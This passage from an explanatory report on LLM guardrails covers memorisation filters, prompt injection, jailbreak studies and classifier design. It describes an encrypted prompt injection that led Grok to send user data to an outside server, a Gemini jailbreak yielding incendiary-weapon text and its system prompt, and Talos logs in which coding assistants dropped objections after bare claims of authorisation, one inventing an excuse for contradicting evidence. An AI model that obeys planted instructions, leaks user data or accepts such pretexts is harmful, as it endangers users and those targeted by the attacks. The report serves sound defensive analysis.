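Most of the rails in earlier sections failed because they interpreted a text differently from the model. MemFree avoids this problem by working on the same tokens as the model, and it worked as designed. Its rule was too narrow, because people still regard a passage as copied when a few words are different. Normalising the text first would undo changes in capitals or spacing, but not the use of synonyms.

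### The cost of a looser rule

A developer could shorten the sequences on the list or also block near matches. Either change would block more copies, but also more ordinary language. Even with ten-token sequences, MemFree prevents a model from writing "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog."

Ippolito and colleagues estimated how often the filter would block correct answers by checking the reference answers to standard language tasks. In a collection of summaries of US bills, 88.6% contained at least one sequence that the filter would block. Some of these were chance matches, which are more likely in a long text, but others were names of laws such as the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, which a summary can hardly paraphrase. The filter affected one Russian task far more, blocking 43% of all its sequences. The tokenizer was built mainly for English and splits Russian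 words into many pieces, so ten tokens cover much less text.

Software licences are a particular problem because developers are supposed to copy them word for word. The common ones appear in so many code repositories that a list of frequent sequences would almost certainly include them. A developer who asked for one would get a version with a few words changed and no warning, which is arguably worse than a refusal. A looser matching rule could also block a new licence that resembles an old one.

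Ippolito and colleagues suggest leaving sources that the model may copy, such as Wikipedia and legal documents, off the list. This would help with the names of laws, but legal documents can also contain personal data. *Hubble* (2025), a set of models for studying memorisation, used court cases with biographical details of the defendants.

A later filter, described in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025), limits the list to copyrighted works. It stores their text as 25-character sequences in a Bloom filter and joins consecutive matches into one long quotation, which helps distinguish a reply that shares a stock phrase with a book from one that copies a paragraph. Joining the matches also helps the filter find passages stitched together from shorter quotes. The filter is guaranteed to find every exact quotation of 25 characters or more, but this guarantee does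 not cover paraphrases.

### Books from deployed models

Companies that run chatbots usually add safety training and other checks, but GPT-Neo had neither. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether four commercial models would still reproduce books. The table gives the share of the first Harry Potter novel that they recovered from each model between August and September 2025.

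| Model | Share of the book recovered | Jailbreak needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Ahmed and colleagues measure copying with a program that finds runs of identical words, joins runs separated by only a few differing words, and discards any joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words. It therefore still detects a copy with one word changed in each paragraph, and it ignores stock phrases, which are far too short to count. This avoids much of the trade-off that MemFree faces, but the program needs the original book and a long stretch of finished output, so it would be hard to use on a reply while the model is still writing it.

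The table shows each model's best single run, and the settings differed, so the results can't be used to rank the models. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an open model was known to have memorised, but most of their experiments still recovered 10% or less of the book. They notified the four companies in September 2025 and found 90 days later that the method still worked on some of the systems. Newer models have since replaced all four.

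### What OpenAI and GitHub report

OpenAI has added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing books and news articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In *Bloom Filter Emerged as Key Evidence in OpenAI Copyright Dispute*, the engineer Bhayani cites a press report that Project Giraffe, the company's internal work on the problem, used a Bloom filter. OpenAI has not published the design.

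The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 verbatim copies, a rate of 0.00012%. The longest copies that experts identified in users' chats were 29 and 43 words long. In a parallel case over books, OpenAI's brief of the same title puts the rate at 0.00007% or less.

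These rates are very low, but the first still means about 1,200 copies per billion conversations. It counts only verbatim copies, a definition that Ippolito and colleagues found too narrow. It also covers all conversations, most of which presumably had nothing to do with the publishers' articles, so we can learn little from it about what happens when someone tries to get one. OpenAI reports that the publishers' experts used over 250 million prompts and obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, with an average of less than 4.4% of the text of each of those. Those tests included non-public models and settings that ChatGPT users don't have.

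The publishers dispute the sample. In a motion for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations and replaced more than a million of those chosen for the sample, and they ask the court to bar the company from relying on the sample. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the court had not ruled on summary judgment by early November. A judge has also ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs from before it added the filter. Comparing those with later logs could show how much the filter reduces verbatim copying, which the 24 copies cannot show.

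GitHub's filter still relies on matching. According to its current documentation, GitHub on code referencing, Copilot compares about 150 characters of a suggestion and the code around it with an index of the site's public repositories. Typically, fewer than 1% of suggestions match. GitHub refreshes the index every few months, so the filter may miss recent code. Customers can block matches, or allow them and see where the code came from and which licence applies. GitHub introduced the second option in *Preview* (2022), admitting that blocking "doesn't address all use cases". Showing the source works well for licence text, because the developer gets the exact words and can follow the terms. It would work poorly for a memorised phone number, because a link to the source would confirm that the number was real.

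### Why personal data needs a different rule

Copyright protects the wording of a text but not the facts in it. OpenAI relies on this in its defence, and the court has already rejected the publishers' claim that summarising the facts in their articles infringes copyright. With personal data, the harm comes from revealing the fact, however it is worded. If a model has memorised a woman's phone number and gives it out in a new sentence, that sentence may match nothing in the training data. The number alone is often shorter than ten tokens, so MemFree could let the whole number through. Many of the near-copies that got past MemFree were lists of numbers.

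Storing only frequent sequences also works less well for personal data than for novels. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) points out that models can memorise text they have seen only once. Most private phone numbers probably do not appear ten times on the web. A larger Bloom filter could hold the rare sequences, but the model could still put the same number in a different sentence.

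Most measurements of memorised personal data come from open models, whose training data researchers can inspect. In *Private Memorization Editing* (2025), the older model GPT-J correctly completed email addresses from its training data 16% of the time when prompted with the text around them. That is not an estimate for current chatbots, which have safety training and often output filters. *Hubble* adds that a model can reveal personal details indirectly. In the project's early experiments, even small models trained on chat histories revealed what the speakers were like. A filter that looks for copied text would miss this kind of leak because there is no copied text to match.

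Changes to training can reduce memorisation before any filter is involved. Removing duplicate passages from the training data makes memorisation less likely but does not rule it out. Differentially private training mathematically guarantees a limit on how much any single example can influence the model, but Ippolito and colleagues noted in 2022 that it produced worse models and that no leading language model used it.

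A rail such as OpenAI's Contains PII can cover part of the gap at the output, because it detects phone numbers regardless of the surrounding words. But it cannot distinguish between numbers the model memorised, made up or copied from the shop's contact page, so the shop would have to list its own numbers as exceptions.

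## Grok and Gemini in August 2026: encrypted instructions and leaked user data

In August 2026, the security company Adversa AI published an attack that plants instructions on a web page the victim asks a chatbot to summarise. *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) reports that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, followed such instructions and sent the user's data to an outside server. The attack is more like the later contest against AI agents than the 2023 NeMo test or the SaTML contest, in which the attacker was the person typing to the bot.

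The testers had encrypted the instructions, so a filter that scans text as written could not read them. Grok then decrypted them with its built-in code execution tool and acted on them. OpenAI's library can decode common notations before the check, but that would not have decrypted these instructions.

The code tool returned the instructions in plain text, so a check on its output could have read them. Adversa AI, which sells a security product for coding agents, writes that its product stopped the same attack at about this point. Such a check would still make mistakes, as the prompt injection detectors in earlier tests did.

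### What got out

The testers used Grok's website with browsing available and asked Grok to summarise a page they had prepared. Grok sent out the user's name, approximate location and subscription tier, along with every prompt the user had typed in that conversation, without showing a warning or asking for confirmation. The demonstration conversation included a private health summary as an example of what could leak.

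The leak Adversa AI describes covers only the conversation in which the user asked for the summary, although the phrase "chat histories" in the coverage suggests everything a user has ever typed. The coverage also calls the attack "zero-click", which means that the user does nothing further after asking. The attacker still has to get the user to ask about the right page, which SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) notes could take some persuasion.

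In the test of Google's Gemini, the tester typed the encrypted prompt directly, so there was no unsuspecting user and no personal data at stake. Gemini produced several paragraphs about building an incendiary weapon, which it would normally refuse to write. In a variation of the test, it revealed its hidden system instructions, which matched a version that other researchers had already published.

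The Grok attack would not work on Gemini because Gemini's code tool cannot access outside websites, lead researcher Rony Utevsky explained in The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*. The attack could get forbidden questions and answers past the filters but could not send anything to the attacker.

Adversa AI gives no success rate for either chatbot. It reports that the rate against Gemini fell sharply between June and August, but does not know whether Google changed its filters, its model or both. The demonstration so far shows that Grok could leak this data, but not how reliably the attack works.

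### Who knew, and whether anyone was harmed

Adversa AI reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June 2026, directly and through xAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security problems. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no details and no date for a fix. The testers contacted xAI again on 4 and 10 August and received no answer. The attack still worked on 19 August, and the next day they published their account without the text used in the attack. They never told Google, whose disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks.

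SpaceX, which acquired xAI earlier in 2026, did not reply to The Register. On 25 August, Arntz (2026) wrote in *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* that xAI had still taken no action. Neither xAI nor the testers appear to have announced a fix since.

xAI seems to have been slow with at least one other report. According to Kahan (2026), in *שלושה מחקרים ישראליים, שורה של מחדלים*, an article for the Israeli news site ynet, the security company Profero reported a separate flaw in xAI's Grok Bot agents on 24 August. It was still open more than 75 days and 240 software updates later. Nor is xAI the only company with this kind of problem. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) mentions that in the same week another team got Microsoft 365 Copilot to send out a password from a user's inbox.

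No published account identifies a real victim of the Grok attack. OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026), an entry in an incident database, calls the harm "actual and ongoing" and lists passwords among the stolen data. But an AI system wrote that assessment, and the testers reported neither such harm nor stolen passwords. Smith's *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History* describes the event as a demonstration, which fits the evidence better.

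The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring, because a victim would have received an ordinary summary and had no reason to complain. xAI's records might show whether Grok sent other users' data to strange addresses, but the company does not appear to have said whether it checked them.

### Three conditions for a leak

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three properties that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Grok had all three. It held the user's details and prompts, it read a stranger's web page, and it could follow the page's instructions to open any address. Gemini's code tool had no way to communicate with the outside.

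A leak of this kind needs all three at once, so its probability cannot be higher than that of the least likely condition:

P(leak) ≤ min(P(private data), P(untrusted text), P(way out))

This holds whether or not the conditions are independent. If a developer completely removes one of them, the probability is zero however well the attacker disguises the instructions, whereas a detector can't guarantee a probability of zero.

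The conditions also fit the earlier cases if the user counts as a source of untrusted text and the bot's reply counts as a way for data to leave. A public support bot has to read and answer what strangers type, so private data is the only condition its developer can realistically remove. A personal assistant has a trusted user and needs private data to be useful, so its developer has to work on untrusted text from other sources and the ways data can leave.

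Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) discusses an assistant that has all three properties in normal use, because it reads incoming email, searches the owner's inbox and sends replies. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) summarises the rule as allowing an agent at most two of the properties in one session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Meta defines the third property more widely than Willison, to include making changes as well as sending data out, so it covers an agent that deletes files on a stranger's instructions, which does harm even if no data leaves.

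### What the limits cost

The simplest way to limit leaks is to keep data away from the model. Grok did not need the user's name or subscription tier to summarise a web page, so xAI could probably have withheld both from that task without anyone noticing. The user's prompts are harder to withhold, because a chatbot needs the earlier conversation to answer follow-up questions.

Adversa AI recommends using a separate copy of the model, with no tools or passwords, to read untrusted text. This copy would return only structured data, such as a few fixed fields, to the copy that has access to private information. A shop could have it read emailed complaints and return the order number, the product and one of six reasons. The main model would not receive the email, so instructions hidden in it would be unlikely to reach that model. But a complaint about a kettle that burned a customer's hand might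 be filed under "faulty item" along with complaints about loose lids. The arrangement also needs a second model call, and it works poorly for the Grok user because a summary is free text, which can carry instructions.

A second limit is to enforce each user's permissions outside the model. When the shop's bot looks up an order, the database checks who is logged in and returns only that customer's orders, regardless of the model's query. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without settling which actions it may take there. Security teams therefore have to verify whom the agent is acting for. *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely*, an article by the consulting firm Convective, also recommends narrow, read-only credentials, so that a manipulated model can do little damage.

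This takes more work to build than giving the bot one account that can read everything. Every tool has to pass on the user's identity, and a customer who has lost her password can't get help with her order. Staff who want to know which customers bought a recalled kettle need a separate route with its own permissions.

Permission checks that let each employee look up only their own number would have prevented the leak in the 2023 NeMo test. They would not have protected the Grok user, because the data belonged to the user whose session it was, and Grok was therefore entitled to read all of it.

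The remaining option is to control where the system can send data. A developer can give it a list of approved addresses and block requests to any other. This barely restricts the shop's bot, which needs to link only to the shop's own pages and perhaps a courier's tracking site. The block has to cover links and images in replies as well as the bot's own requests, because a browser fetches images automatically and a web address can contain data. Approved sites also have to be ones where outsiders cannot read the data sent to them.

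A browsing assistant is much harder to restrict, because people use it to open pages that nobody listed in advance. Adversa AI suggests asking the user to confirm each new destination and showing the full address with the data filled in. The Grok user would then have seen her own name and prompts in the address. The system should refuse when no one is available to confirm, which means that an agent working overnight would stop at the first unfamiliar site.

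Confirmation also works only if people read what they approve. Evoke Security (2025) objects that requiring confirmation shifts the burden to the user, "which we know fails". The company sells security for AI agents, so it benefits from showing that simple rules fall short, but most people who have clicked through a cookie notice without reading it will recognise the problem.

The testers also want operators to record every tool call with its actual contents, and to raise an alert when an agent reads untrusted text, runs code and then contacts an unfamiliar address. If a page contains both encrypted text and instructions for decrypting it, they advise flagging it for review rather than blocking it, because programming tutorials contain the same combination. The tool call records will themselves contain personal data, so the operator has to protect them too.

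### Encoded data and the duty to report

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data remain personal data in encoded form if someone can realistically recover them. Article 4 defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Under recital 26, whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, given their cost, the time they take and the technology available. A phone number in another notation takes seconds to convert back, so its legal status does not depend on whether the output rail detected it.

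Strongly encrypted data may not count as personal data for someone without the key. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying the people concerned. An attacker who chose the code or holds the key does have such a way.

The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, is responsible for reporting a breach. For the support bot, that is normally the shop. If a supplier runs the bot on the shop's behalf, the supplier has to tell the shop about a breach without undue delay. Under Article 33, the shop then has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. This exception might cover a leaked order number with nothing attached to it, but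 almost certainly not a health summary with a name.

If the risk is high, Article 34 also requires the controller to inform the people affected without undue delay. The controller need not do so if protective measures made the data unintelligible to whoever obtained them, as with a stolen laptop that has an encrypted disk. A controller whose bot encoded the data at the attacker's request could not rely on this exception.

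In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring a report to the authority only when the risk is high.

A demonstration like the one on Grok probably does not start the breach notification period if the testers extracted only their own data, but it does give the company a good reason to search its records for other cases. In its guidelines, the European Data Protection Board treats a controller as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data, and expects a prompt investigation before then. A company without records of what its agent sent, and where, will have trouble reaching that certainty or ruling out a breach.

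### What hackers typed to their own assistants

The Grok attack took some knowledge of cryptography and a prepared website. On 4 August, about two weeks before the attack was published, Cisco's threat research group Talos released *Keep going bro, you've got this*, which examines prompt logs from computers on which hackers ran AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding. Most of the time the hacker wrote something like "I'm allowed to do this", and the model complied. Other hackers presented the work as a security contest or split it into parts that looked harmless separately.

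In one case, the operator of a bulk-mail business wanted to send messages to tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that the recipients had not signed up and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The operator claimed they were former users of the site. The file names contradicted this claim, but the model withdrew its objection without checking and made up an explanation for them.

Models sometimes refused. Several asked for proof of authorisation before testing a company's systems, which is sensible because they cannot verify such claims. But one began to resist an operator of attack software only after it had supplied the basic tools. Another hacker met refusals and switched to a model without safety training. With no guardrail to stop it, that hacker's agent later copied an app's database with more than 1,300 users.

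Cisco Talos does not say how many hackers, logs or requests it examined, so its study cannot be used to estimate how often a plain claim works or how rare encoding is. The sample also leans towards careless hackers. Nick Biasini of Talos said in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) that the researchers found the logs because hackers had accidentally exposed them online. Someone careful enough to encrypt instructions may be less likely to leave a prompt history on an open server.

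The larger limitation is that such logs can record only some kinds of attack. These hackers were asking their own assistants for help with code. In the Grok attack, the hostile text is on a web page and the evidence ends up with the victim's chatbot provider. The Talos sample was therefore very unlikely to include a case like it, so the two findings are compatible.

The study also doesn't show that encoding would stay rare if models stopped accepting plain claims, since hackers had little reason to try anything harder. Biasini acknowledged to Axios that this is difficult for models because security professionals make the same requests for legitimate reasons. Biasini advised companies to build their own guardrails rather than trust the model's. Cisco sells guardrails, although the finding that attackers rarely use clever disguises doesn't obviously help sell them.

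Convective concludes from the logs that most teams test their guardrails against the wrong threat, and that they should start with ordinary pretexts, such as politely repeating a claim of authority. This advice is easy to follow, but the conclusion is broader than the sample supports, because the logs cover people using coding tools and include no attacks on systems like a shop's support bot. An equivalent pretext for a support bot would be a user writing, "I'm the account holder and I've lost my password." A database that checks the login would reject that request whether it was encoded or not.

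Some personal data leaks without any prompt. Kahan reported that in November 2026 the security company Claroc found 37,571 live apps made with xAI's Grok Build tool, 35,578 of which anyone could open without a password. Claroc estimated that between 650 and 800 held highly sensitive information. One contained a list of more than 3,500 hospital employees. The tool's default setting let anyone with the link open an app, and public internet records made the links easy to find.

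## Anthropic's classifiers: reading the request and the reply together

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, larger detectors meant to avoid both the blind spots of fixed rules and the bias of some small detectors against any disguised text. The classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons rather than for personal data, so the results only partly apply to a shop's support bot.

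### Written rules that produce the training examples

The method starts with a constitution, a list in plain English of what the model may and may not help with. For example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but may not help someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes requests and replies for the categories on the list (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025).

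Anthropic then varies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, which often involve encoding, and sometimes combines these changes. The meaning stays the same, so the label does too. The classifier therefore gets the same request in many forms, all with the same label, which is close to what Robust Intelligence asked of any guardrail in 2023. Anthropic varies both harmful and harmless examples, whereas Akhi had disguised only attacks.

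One classifier judges the request. It is trained, among other things, to block messages that set up a code, because nobody could understand the coded reply without seeing the request. Another classifier judges the reply as the model writes it. After each token, it estimates how likely the finished reply is to be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can read the reply as it appears, but the system can't retract what it has already shown them. This probably matters little for weapons instructions, which take pages, but a phone number could appear in full before the estimate rises.

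### What outside testers found

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 took an active part. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to a whole set of dangerous questions. The set had ten questions, and the reward was up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent more than 3,000 hours on the attacks. The testers submitted 113 reports, but none described an attack that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model.

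The prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so it was far too strict to use. Anthropic then built a more lenient version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. With the classifiers, Claude blocked over 95% of them, up from 14% without. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. The classifiers also increased the computation needed by 23.7%.

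These figures describe different versions of the system. The 3,000 hours of attacks tested the version that refused 44% of traffic, while the 0.38-point figure comes from a version that covered only chemical weapons and faced automated attacks. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of subjects, the false positive rate was about 1.74%. The 0.38-point figure therefore seems to be low partly because that version guarded a narrower subject.

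In a sample of the testers' prompts, 14% produced a harmful answer when the model had only its safety training. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants had by the end, one with a universal jailbreak and another with something close to one. Encoding was among the methods that worked. The result resembles that of the SaTML competition, where nearly every attempt failed but every defence was broken.

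The participants had some advantages that a real attacker would lack. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, the company could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered the classifiers.

### Replies that look harmless alone

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses found in further testing. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through a long harmless text, or get the model to disguise its reply so that it made sense only when read with the request.

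Suppose a user asks the shop's bot to give another customer's phone number in a private code, and the bot replies with a list of ordinary words. An output classifier that checks only the reply can't tell it from an innocent list. A classifier that also checks the request can recognise that the user asked for a phone number in code and that the model complied, so it can block the reply without decoding the number.

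The 2026 system therefore uses an exchange classifier, which reads the request first, then reads the request and reply together as the model writes the reply. This also helps with requests split into scattered pieces, because the model often puts the pieces together when it starts to answer.

Anthropic paid testers to attack both designs and counted "high-risk" vulnerabilities, which are attacks that get answers to at least six of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. The testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's rate is about half as high, but the difference could be chance, because at the separate classifiers' rate the testers would have found only about four in 226,000 attempts.

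The exchange classifier was also a larger model than the old output classifier. Sharma and colleagues had found that larger classifiers are more robust, so size may account for part of any improvement. But Anthropic gave the exchange classifier no special training. It was an ordinary input classifier that was shown the reply as well as the request.

Disguising a request can also make the model's answer less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of very hard science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another. The smaller models Maddula tested also did worse with altered text. The lower accuracy gives some protection against a person who wants reliable instructions for a long chemical process. It probably protects a phone number much less, since the model only has to copy a few digits correctly.

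### Signals from inside the model

The exchange classifier costs 50% more to run than the pair it replaced. Anthropic brought the cost down mainly with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the answering model computes anyway. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations, which represent what the model has worked out about the text so far. The probe gives each number a weight, adds them up and turns the total into a probability of harm:

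*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations from all layers, *w* holds the weights learned in training, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. During training, Anthropic averages the totals over 16 tokens so that one odd token does not decide the result. In Cunningham and colleagues' worked example for open models, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

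A probe should also depend less on spelling than other checks do, because it uses the answering model's internal representation of the text. If the model can decode a disguised request well enough to answer it, its activations must represent the meaning in some form, whatever characters the user typed. If it can't, its answer is unlikely to be much use to the attacker.

This argument has a gap, because the probe learned from examples to recognise meaning in the activations, and an unfamiliar kind of obfuscation might produce activations unlike any in its training. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes internal signals as much harder to manipulate than a model's final output, but it offers this as an explanation and reports no measurement of it.

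Some indirect evidence comes from about 7,000 exchanges from earlier rounds of testing. On these, the probe did nearly as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model. The two together did better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. However, the probe flagged more harmless science questions, and the attacks in these exchanges were old ones that had not been aimed at it.

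Building a probe requires access to a model's activations. A business that rents a model over the internet normally lacks that access, so it depends on the provider to build the probe.

### Costs and remaining failures

The final system runs the probe on all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of the total, to an exchange classifier. The system then combines the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's. An intermediate version had a small classifier in place of the probe. Cunningham and colleagues compare all four designs, with costs relative to the separate classifiers:

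| Design | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers found eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts against the three designs that read the whole exchange. At the old rate, they would have found about 19. This comparison is better evidence for using context than any single row, although the questions and rewards changed between rounds.

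The clearest gain is in cost, as Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, but that figure compares the new system's 0.05% refusal rate with a 0.38-percentage-point increase from 2025. That increase was measured against an unguarded model and came from a filter for chemical weapons only. The final system refused about a third less often than the separate classifiers in the table, but more often than the two intermediate designs.

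Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. Expert testers outside the paid programme did find some for the intermediate version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### One million requests

Because hostile requests are rare, the difference between false positive rates of 1% and 0.05% matters a great deal. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them hostile, and its filter catches 95 of the hostile ones. The table uses four false positive rates, including 44% for the 2025 prototype and 0.05% for the final system. It treats the 0.38-point increase as a rate.

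| False positive rate | Innocent requests blocked | Hostile share of everything blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | about 440,000 | 0.02% |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.38% | about 3,800 | 2.4% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 16% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, a person reviewing the blocked requests would find one real attack in every 106. At 0.05%, it would be about one in six, which a small team could work through. The rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the blocked requests to be attacks. Catching all 100 attacks instead of 95 would barely change these shares.

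In a million requests, the probe would flag about 55,000. Refusing them all would make the system worse than a filter with a 1% false positive rate. The two-stage design instead sends them to the second stage for closer inspection, so most of the affected users never notice.

### Harmless partners for risky text

*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from a security team at the Chinese company Ant Group, trains a detector for AI agents on examples similar to the harmless disguised ones that Akhi planned to add. The team lists 185 kinds of risk, including attacks hidden by encoding, and has 74 open language models write pairs of examples, each with a risky text and a harmless one that shares its surface features.

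An encoded attack should be paired with a harmless text that is also encoded, perhaps a developer's question about an encoded value in a settings file. Encoding then appears in both harmful and harmless examples, so treating it as a sign of an attack doesn't improve the detector's accuracy. Other models check the labels and discard examples on which they disagree. After translation, the training data covers 133 languages and includes about 935,000 requests, slightly more than half of them harmless.

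On the team's own request test, the largest version caught 98.6% of risky texts, and its published scores imply that it blocked about 4% of harmless ones. On texts adapted from five other collections, it caught 97.6% of risky texts but blocked about a third of harmless ones. Those collections exist to test attacks, so their harmless texts probably look more suspicious than everyday messages. But even the 4% rate would block about 42,000 of every million harmless requests. The scores also combine all kinds of risk, so they do not show how well the pairing worked on encoded text.

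Protect AI v2, the small detector that Red Hat recommended, did much worse on the team's test. It caught 53% of the risky requests and, by the same calculation, blocked 40% of the harmless ones. The comparison is rather unfair, since Protect AI trained the detector only on English and only to find prompt injections.

SingGuard-NSFA judges requests and replies separately. The team chose this so that the detector would not have to keep track of conversations, which makes it easier to run at scale. In its fast mode, it takes 45 to 57 milliseconds per text, depending on the model's size. But it would be as likely to miss a reply in a private code as Anthropic's old output classifier was, so it would have to catch the request. Its category for leaks in replies covers passwords and access keys rather than names and phone numbers, so the shop would still need a separate rail for personal data of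 that kind.

### How the deployed filters changed in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. It deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this buffer a "safety margin". Blocked requests go to a less capable Claude model instead of being refused, which makes false positives less disruptive because the user still gets an answer.

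It also lets Anthropic accept more of them. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, the company said under 5% of sessions were affected. That figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.05%, because a session may contain many requests and the new filters cover more subjects.

Within days, Amazon researchers reported a way past the cybersecurity filter. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. Anthropic found that much weaker models could produce the same results, so the bypass seems to have exposed little of value to an attacker. It still retrained the classifier, which now blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

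The biology filter, by contrast, became less strict. At launch it blocked almost every biology question. Anthropic then rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in testing. Questions about lab results or symptoms now mostly get through, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do not. The change took about two months from launch, and a company using a list of regular expressions would have struggled to make the same distinction.

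Users can report false positives only if they know that a filter has acted. Anthropic originally hid Fable 5's safeguards against using it to develop advanced language models. It then made the safeguards visible, apologised, and told Fortune (2026) that hiding them had been "the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that users might get more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

None of these filters would protect a secret in the shop's system prompt, so a shop that put customer records there would have to guard them itself. Anthropic says its cybersecurity classifiers don't cover attempts to extract a system prompt, and adds that it publishes its own system prompts.

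## What has been proved about the limits of filters

Every defence in the 2024 competition was broken, but that does not prove that a better one is impossible. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have tried to prove that certain filters cannot exist. The relevance of their theorems to an operator depends on the premises, some of which fit a shop's support bot much better than others.

### Rules about what a program does

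Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe a filter as a function that leaves permitted texts alone and replaces the rest with something permitted, such as a refusal:

*f*(*x*) = *x* if *x* is in *P*; otherwise *f*(*x*) = *x*′, where *x*′ is in *P*

Here *P* is the set of permitted texts. An operator can define it by form ("no text containing these words") or by meaning ("no instructions for tax fraud"). The first argument concerns rules about meaning. Language models read and write computer programs, and whether a program breaks such a rule depends on what it does when it runs, since programmers can write the same behaviour in endless ways. By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Such a question is called undecidable. So no filter can apply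 this kind of rule correctly to every program.

No filter can always tell whether a program will ever email out the shop's customer list. If one could, we could use it to find out whether any harmless calculation finishes, by adding a last step that emails the list. The combined program would send the list only if the calculation finished, so predicting the email would also settle whether the calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program.

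In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) describes a program that searches for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, so certifying it as safe would mean proving the conjecture, which was still an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026.

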